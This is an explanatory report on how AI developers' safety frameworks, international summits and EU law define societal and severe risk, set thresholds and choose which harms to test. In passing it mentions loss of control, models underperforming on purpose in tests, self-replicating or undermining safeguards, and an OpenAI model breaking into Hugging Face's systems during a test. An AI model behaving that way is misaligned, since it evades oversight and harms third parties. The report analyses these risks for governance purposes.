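# How frontier AI safety testing defines societal risk, and who should help define it

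## What a definition of societal risk does in a safety test

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test new models for dangers before release, as do some public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger.

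Some of these policies, and some of the government documents behind them, refer to risks to society. Broadly, a societal risk is a possible harm to many people at once, or to institutions they share, such as elections, courts or the labour market, rather than to a single user. Writers agree on little beyond that. One means a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help, another means a slow decline in the reliability of news, and a third means mass unemployment. The choice matters in practice because a safety test starts from a named harm, and every later step depends on that harm.

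### From a named harm to a release decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established standards from other industries and divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Much of the selection happens in planning, when an organisation decides which kinds of impact to emphasise, whom to consult, which tools to use and how much risk to accept.

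In testing for biological weapons risk, for example, testers first name the harm: a person with little training uses an AI model to produce a pathogen, and many people die. They then write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how this could happen. It covers who the person is, what they would have to obtain and learn, where the AI model could help, and what might stop them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes such an account as a causal path from the AI model's characteristics, through hazards and hazardous situations, to the harm.

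From that path the testers choose an ability they can measure, such as how much the model helps a novice plan laboratory work. They then run a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Caputo and colleagues mention one design in which testers measure how much better people perform with the model than with a baseline such as ordinary internet search. The gain is evidence of marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what people could already do without it.

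The testers then compare the result with a threshold the company set in advance. If the model falls below it, the company can go ahead. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft, and estimates the risk that remains. It then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, describes the same sequence of evaluations against capability thresholds, safeguards, and conditions for halting development or deployment.

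Developers must define a harm before they can set a testable threshold for it. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government advised developers to tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Its example of an objective was to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud.

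Suppose a developer's list of risks includes pathogens, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, but not the loss of public trust in elections. Nobody at the company describes how a model might erode that trust, so nobody chooses which of the model's abilities to measure, builds a test or sets a threshold. When managers decide whether to release the model, they have many test results but none about elections, even though they may have followed their own policy exactly.

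Developers can narrow this gap. In the same document, the UK government advised them to consider unexpected findings from exploratory work and expert forecasts as well as predefined tests. Ziosi and colleagues also note that, under existing standards, organisations should revise their objectives as evidence comes in. A company may also study elections in a research programme separate from its safety framework. But the framework sets no threshold for findings from such a programme, so it doesn't require the company to act on them.

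### Risk, tolerance and two kinds of threshold

Safety engineers define risk by two quantities, the probability of a harm and its severity. Where both are numbers, one can multiply them. A 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths:

0.01 × 1,000 = 0.10 × 100 = 10

Many people would still not treat those two prospects as equal, and multiplying probability by severity hides the difference. A risk manager can avoid this by plotting probability and severity on separate axes of a grid. In an illustration by Caputo and colleagues, an 85 per cent chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the first harm and a 5 per cent chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

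Where the line falls on the grid depends on risk tolerance, the most risk a decision-maker is willing to accept. Risk tolerance is a judgement about what the benefits are worth and who should bear the harm, so test results cannot determine it.

A risk threshold turns that judgement into a stated limit on probability and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template: a model may increase the probability that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage by at most Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer might set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This threshold includes neither a probability nor an amount of damage, so readers cannot work out from the threshold alone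 how much risk the company has accepted.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to check. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, with a risk model linking the two. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly use capability thresholds, as a proxy for risk. They object that a capability threshold captures the possibility of harm but often omits outside factors, such as who the attackers are.

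That objection is stronger for elections than for pathogens. A test can show that a model writes convincing false news stories, but whether voters then stop believing election results depends on newspapers, social media platforms, political parties and existing public trust, none of which is a property of the model. Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar view about fundamental rights, arguing that capability thresholds fit poorly where a model's performance does not reveal the risk.

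### The comparison with aviation

People who want numerical limits for AI often point to aircraft. Under US guidance, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet of 1,000 airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time.

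The legal definition matches this reasoning. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation, defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The FAA also had a long record to draw on. It established its system safety criteria in 1970 and revised them in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), citing accidents and incidents that resulted from failures in airplane systems.

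British nuclear regulation uses two limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Limits like these work because people agree on what to count. A death is a definite event, investigators can often establish its cause, and deaths from separate accidents can be added together. Financial losses are almost as easy to count, which is why the template for cybercrime can at least be filled in. Koessler and colleagues report that engineers in other industries use "societal risk" to mean the risk that one event kills a group of people, which can be measured in deaths.

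Lost trust in elections has no agreed unit of measurement. One could count the percentage points by which trust falls in a survey, the number of people who stop voting, or the number of losing candidates who refuse to concede. These measures can move in different directions, and there is no accepted way to convert any of them into deaths or dollars. A fall in trust is not always a harm, since voters who learn that an election was rigged ought to trust it less. Someone has to decide which losses of trust count, and how heavily, before anyone can rate their severity. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as disinformation lack suitable metrics. Caputo and colleagues describe damage to the information environment as seemingly "inherently qualitative".

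Such harms can still go on the list, because a regulator can act on a hazard without knowing its probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the non-binding circular that explains the rule, exempts some cabin safety equipment, including emergency lighting, from the probability requirement. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not determine the probability of the various scenarios. It asks manufacturers for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. The parallel with elections is only partial, because everyone knows how bad a failed evacuation is, while the severity of harm to public trust is disputed.

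The comparison has other limits. AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, held a workshop during the AI Action Summit in 2025, where experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and researchers. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports two difficulties raised there. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list all the ways in which people will use them. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when its experts began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer to the lack of data, because more data may become available over time. It is a weaker answer for a harm that has no unit of measurement, because a longer record of incidents is of little use until people agree on what to record.

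### The summits of 2023 and 2024

The UK government's *Emerging processes*, published on 27 October 2023, gave "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as examples of the risks that would be the focus of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Misuse means that a person uses a model for a harmful purpose. Loss of control means that an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

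*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's own introduction to the event, was narrower. As updated on 31 October, it kept only misuse and loss of control as areas of focus. The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise wider societal risks, including misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, but considered them best addressed by existing international processes and each country's domestic policy. This division of labour was defensible, since other bodies were already working on those subjects. It also meant that the new international effort on frontier safety began with the societal category largely outside its remit.

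The categories also overlapped. The UK government had also published a discussion paper for the summit, which it said did not represent policy, on misuse, societal harms and loss of control. The paper covered degradation of the information environment, labour market disruption and bias under societal harms, but put disinformation and influence operations under misuse. So the summit's focus would include a foreign agency that spreads large numbers of false stories during an election, but not millions of ordinary users who fill the internet with unreliable text, even if voters ended up equally confused.

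Some of those present objected to the ranking. The UK government's statement after the summit recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It also recorded a suggestion that wider societal risks may pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The summary of one roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, described the already known societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy" (UK government, 2023).

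The request for thresholds came from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, and more organisations joined later. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Thresholds could be model capabilities, estimates of risk or something else. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government announced that, in a parallel agreement, 27 nations had agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons.

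The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe" or "societal". Societal risks appear once, in a list of good practices, where the companies promise to prioritise research on them. The promise to stop applies only to risks for which a company has set a threshold, and the companies were free to set none for societal risks.

The commitments also left largely open who should decide. Companies were to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They were also to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as civil society, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks and the framework. Caputo and colleagues call setting acceptable risk levels "an important political question" that governments, in the absence of regulation, are leaving to the companies. Participants at the OECD workshop also accepted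 that thresholds involve value judgements, and warned that a numerical limit can hide them.

Which harms count and who decides are separate questions, though people often argue about them as one. A company could add loss of trust in elections to its list of harms without consulting anybody, and a parliament could hold long hearings and then vote for a list that contains only mass-casualty weapons. People who want a longer list often call for more public involvement because they expect the public to lengthen it, but that prediction could be wrong.

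## How AI companies' safety frameworks define the risks they test for

The Seoul commitments left each company free to decide which risks were severe, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have made similar choices. All five check whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and most also check whether they could carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. When the companies quantify severity, they measure deaths, injuries and financial losses. None of the policies described below has a threshold for damage to an institution such as the press or the courts.

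### What five companies count as severe

OpenAI works from two documents and bases its release decisions on the first, its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). The company counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself).

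For each of these, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

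The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed in May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would exceed both of these limits but neither of the first document's. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because the first sets its own approach to the most serious risks and the second is meant to meet regulators' baseline.

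Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026). Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025), Meta its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). The last three companies may have revised their policies since. Such changes are frequent, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months.

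| Company and policy | Main risks | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
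| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated AI research | "Catastrophic"; the 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as an example |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | "Severe", with no number |
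| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, with no number |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for malicious use |

OpenAI's legal document sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths, while its own framework sets it at thousands. Lowering a threshold from thousands to 50 would cover smaller disasters but no new kinds of harm. For societal risks, the conditions attached to the numbers matter more. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion apply to "a single incident", and in 2023 Anthropic limited catastrophic risk to devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. A harm that builds up over years from many causes can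 fail both conditions, however large it grows.

The frameworks rarely mention society, and mostly in passing. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to share what it learns so that society can make informed choices. It notes that few "societal safeguards" exist against a new pathogen, which could kill millions and disrupt public life. It also assigns much of the problem of AI persuasion to society. On the web page for its policy, Anthropic mentions society as a beneficiary of AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes campaigns that "undermine democratic processes" under harmful manipulation, which is the closest any of these companies comes to naming a shared institution as the thing harmed.

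### The revisions of 2026

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had given up this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

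Much of Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns planning and disclosure. Anthropic sets out its intended safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports, which have a procedure for external review. The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The rewrite therefore changed what Anthropic promises to do about a dangerous model much more than the kind of danger the policy covers.

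OpenAI announced its own revision in August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Early evidence had also suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

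OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* both described this as a rewrite. The changes OpenAI listed were about controlling models, especially during training. It had isolated risky workloads from the internet and expanded automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the workloads it monitored. It did not propose a new category of risk or a new numerical threshold for severe harm.

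OpenAI's April 2025 framework still seems to be in force. The company used it in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, covers containment, monitoring and safeguards against misuse.

The Astra case shows how much a company's response to a risk depends on whether its framework lists that risk. Because OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity, preliminary evidence about one model was enough to trigger the strictest security rules, and many research workloads stayed paused until they met those rules. Under the framework, evidence that Astra was likely to erode trust in the news would not have triggered these measures.

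On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed another kind of limit, in which developers would agree on thresholds for how capable AI becomes relative to people. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first one, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI added that society must answer the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Because the thresholds would apply to a model's general ability, developers could set them without naming a particular societal harm. For the same reason, a tester could not use them to determine whether a less capable model was damaging elections or the news.

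### OpenAI's five criteria, applied to a loss of trust in news

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company says it drew up these five criteria partly with Meta's framework in mind.

One hypothetical case for examining how the frameworks apply is a gradual loss of trust in news that nobody plans. Over ten years, cheap AI-written articles fill search results and social media. Readers come across so many false stories that they begin to doubt accurate ones too. Newspapers lose the subscribers who paid for their reporting, and fewer people find out what their governments are doing.

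OpenAI calls a risk plausible if one can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm. The story above describes most of such a pathway, and the rest is easy to add. People who trust no news outlet may ignore a true warning about an epidemic, and some may die. The pathway does not have to be likely, so the loss of trust probably counts as a plausible risk.

The example has more trouble meeting the measurability criterion. OpenAI requires capability evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Testers could ask readers to tell a model's articles from a journalist's, but models already write fluent news prose, and testers would learn little about the additional damage from a slightly better score. Two models with identical scores could also have very different effects if one had a thousand users and the other a billion. The example fails this criterion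 unless someone devises a test that tracks the harm more closely.

To be severe, the harm must reach the scale in OpenAI's definition. Lost trust has no accepted equivalent in deaths or dollars, but it could conceivably be converted into money. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 1 per cent loss would be about $300 billion, which is within OpenAI's range. Showing that distrust of news had caused the loss would be difficult. Even a good estimate would leave out what many people fear most, that citizens will no longer agree on basic facts.

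Whether the harm is net new depends on how it is described. OpenAI asks whether the outcome could already happen without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. "People trust the news less" fails this test because trust was already falling in many countries before then. However, OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach at the same scale, for the same cost or for the same kind of actor. "One person runs a thousand fake local news sites for a few hundred dollars a month" might pass, since such an operation once needed a large staff. But that describes a deliberate campaign by one person, which was not part of the original example.

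The last criterion excludes the example most clearly. It requires that the severe harms be felt immediately, or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A ten-year decline in trust is not immediate, so it would qualify only if it had no feasible remedy. Partial remedies exist, including technical labels that show where a piece of content came from, which OpenAI supports. Trust may arguably be unusually hard to repair, because people who disbelieve every news outlet will also disbelieve corrections, but a harm that is slow and difficult to reverse does not meet the criterion as OpenAI words it.

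OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria, so it could accept that the loss of trust was real, serious and partly caused by its models and still leave it off the list. The company says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI has some latitude in applying the criteria. It tracks AI self-improvement, for example, even though faster AI research does not injure anyone directly and the company describes the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict". Its concern is that new capabilities might arrive before it can recognise and control their dangers. Although the harm is indirect and uncertain, OpenAI can measure how much AI research speeds up. One sign of the Critical level is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

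OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, called Research Categories, although a nuclear explosion would be severe and immediate. This list covers capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build a bomb would face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. It promises to develop threat models and better tests for the capabilities on this list, and to publish summaries where feasible.

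The other four Research Categories concern model behaviour: acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replicating and undermining safeguards. A societal harm that failed to qualify for the first list mainly because it was hard to measure would seem a natural candidate for this second one. In 2025 OpenAI could have added persuasion, which it was already testing for.

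### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, from December 2023, listed persuasion as a tracked risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI defined the lower levels by comparing a model's writing with human writing of varying quality. It rated some of its models, including GPT-4o, as Medium after experiments with human readers.

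OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. The next day, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the specific definition of severe harm in its new criteria, and that many of the problems it raised required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". To deal with persuasion, the company instead bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations by its users, and supports state laws on labelling AI-generated content.

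The first reason follows almost automatically from defining severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a foreign government swings an election with AI-written messages, the harm will usually fall below that threshold. But this justifies leaving persuasion out only if one already accepts the definition. OpenAI also did not explain why persuasion didn't qualify even as a Research Category.

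The second reason would also apply to biological risk, which OpenAI does test for. Pandemics, too, require a response from the whole of society, and OpenAI promises to contribute to public policy on pandemic preparedness if one of its models reaches the Critical level in biology. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that much of the answer to AI persuasion must come from society, but did not think that this let OpenAI "off the hook".

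Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it. The misuse must also cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the new category put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it.

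So the two companies disagreed about whether manipulation was ready for a threshold. They may have disagreed less about how much harm it could do, since Google DeepMind also requires severe harm but doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would count. A company that sets no such figure can more easily include a risk whose damage it cannot yet estimate, but it also gives outsiders less information for predicting what it will do with a model that scores highly.

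OpenAI brought the subject back in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. It defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI sets out three levels of capability, with examples, for the document's other three categories, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for those categories. It describes no levels for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory", because it believes that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing before it.

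There is a good case for monitoring because an influence operation consists of many accounts and thousands of posts over several weeks. A company may be able to recognise that pattern in its usage records, while a tester who examines one model before release would not see it. But monitoring works only on a service the company runs, so it cannot catch people who download a model and run it themselves. It also begins after the company has decided to release the model. OpenAI now names manipulation as a risk, but has not said what test result would make it delay a release.

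Neither company's category would cover the gradual loss of trust in news. OpenAI's covers strategic and coordinated attempts to influence people. Google DeepMind's covers people whom a model influences as they interact with it, which leaves out those who only read articles that others produced with it. Manipulation is on the border between catastrophic and societal risk partly because it has an identifiable culprit. Testers can imagine what that person would need from the model and check whether it helps, much as they do for a terrorist with a pathogen.

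### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the published policies of twelve companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria by adapting established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each of the 780 resulting judgements, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

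The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practice scored 75 per cent. Companies could therefore improve substantially by adopting one another's practices, without waiting for advances in the science of testing.

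Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally gave weak reasons for leaving known risks off their lists. They also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. Companies concentrated on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that neither explains its omissions nor searches for new risks is unlikely to notice that its list is missing risks.

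Every company also scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, or how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input when they set that level. OpenAI, for example, consults outsiders but gives the public no part in its procedure. When it chooses which capabilities to track, it takes advice "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government and its partners. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends safeguards for each model, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

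Some companies also let the amount of risk they accept depend on what their rivals do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Under one such clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announces the change, and remains more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the company itself decides whether the change would meaningfully increase risk.

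A low score is only limited evidence of danger. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, and acknowledge that practice may differ. A company could run careful tests that it never mentions in its framework, or write an impressive framework and ignore it. The researchers also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and their scoring involved subjective judgement. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so companies lost marks partly for departing from SaferAI's view of good risk management. That matters less for the finding on public input, because whether a company commits to consulting the public is a yes-or-no question.

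Some of the policies have also changed since the study. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite, and version 3.4 might score differently. OpenAI has kept its April 2025 framework but added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has lower numbers for severe harm and a category for manipulation.

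## How laws and public testing institutes define societal risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same figures as a California statute, 50 deaths and $1 billion, and its four categories of risk match a list that independent experts drew up for the European Union. The EU defines the dangers of AI broadly, without numbers, and includes harm to society as a whole, while California's definition is narrow and numerical. New York has since moved close to California's definition. Public institutes can start work without a legal definition, and the UK's AISI studies several societal harms that California's law does not cover.

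### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the term.

According to that sentence, a systemic risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. If only the best models can write a convincing local news story one year, harm from such stories might be specific to those models. If dozens of cheap models can do the same three years later, the harm may have grown but no longer meet this condition. OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar effect, although its baseline is the tools of 2021 and the EU's is the current frontier.

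The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach (how widely people and businesses use them) or from their negative effects on health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition therefore includes harm to society as a cause of market impact. For example, a decline in trust in the courts would count only if it also affected the EU economy, perhaps by making businesses less willing to sign contracts. Any harm on the scale of a whole society would probably meet this requirement easily, but Article 3 contains no measure of "significant".

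It also does not define "society as a whole", though it does define "deep fake" and "AI literacy". The phrase comes last in the list, after four kinds of harm more familiar to lawyers, and seems meant to cover collective harms that the other four miss. If cheap AI-written text drives a local newspaper out of business, no reader has suffered an injury or clearly lost a right, but residents know less about their council. A sceptical company could reply that almost any social change has negative effects on someone, and that such an open phrase gives testers little idea what to look for.

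The same article is more precise about breadth elsewhere. A "widespread infringement" is an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in at least two or three member states, depending on the case. This definition measures how far a harm has spread, but not how serious it is.

Negative effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a company has to take a risk seriously before any damage happens. The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to those products' users. If a model tends to rank job applicants unfairly, dozens of recruitment tools built on it may do the same.

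The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single event. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a slow harm can qualify if it is severe enough. Slow harms fit less easily under the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A ten-year decline in trust in news could therefore be a systemic risk without producing a serious incident.

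### What the Code of Practice adds

A developer could not design a safety test from the EU's definition alone. Much of the missing detail is in a code of practice that independent experts prepared and the EU published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

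The people who led work on the safety chapter had already taken part in the debate over societal risk. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, had chaired a roundtable on the subject at the Bletchley summit. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, both vice-chairs, have written about risk thresholds for AI.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess for each of its most advanced models:

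- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to obtain.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

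Manipulation is the only one of the four risks whose description mentions harm to democratic processes. OpenAI's later definition of manipulation is nearly the same as the Code's. Both definitions require strategy, so neither covers a loss of trust that nobody planned.

A separate process for identifying other systemic risks can still cover unplanned harms of that kind. A signatory first lists the risks that its model could pose, based on the five types of harm in the Act. In doing so, it must draw on a set of examples much longer than any company's list. These include risks to democratic processes, economic security, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and animal welfare, as well as risks from false content and concentration of power. The signatory must also consider past incidents, information about similar models and any relevant information it has received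 from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act's rules on these models.

The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list and decides which ones are systemic. Three characteristics from the Act are essential: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant effect on the EU market, and the potential to spread along the value chain. Six others contribute to the decision but are not essential. They include whether the risk could materialise quickly, would be hard to reverse, could set off other risks, or grows with the number of users.

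The Code is more likely to cover gradual harms than OpenAI's rule, which requires a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility both strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but a slow and partly reversible harm can still qualify.

Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to consider more than a model's abilities when identifying sources of risk. Their list includes a tendency to produce misinformation, discriminatory bias, the number of people using the model, and the vulnerability of the social environment it will enter. The number of users can therefore count towards a model's risk under the Code, but a capability threshold would not capture this factor.

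Once a company has identified a systemic risk, it writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate". The company must also set criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, the criteria must include measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. It can proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

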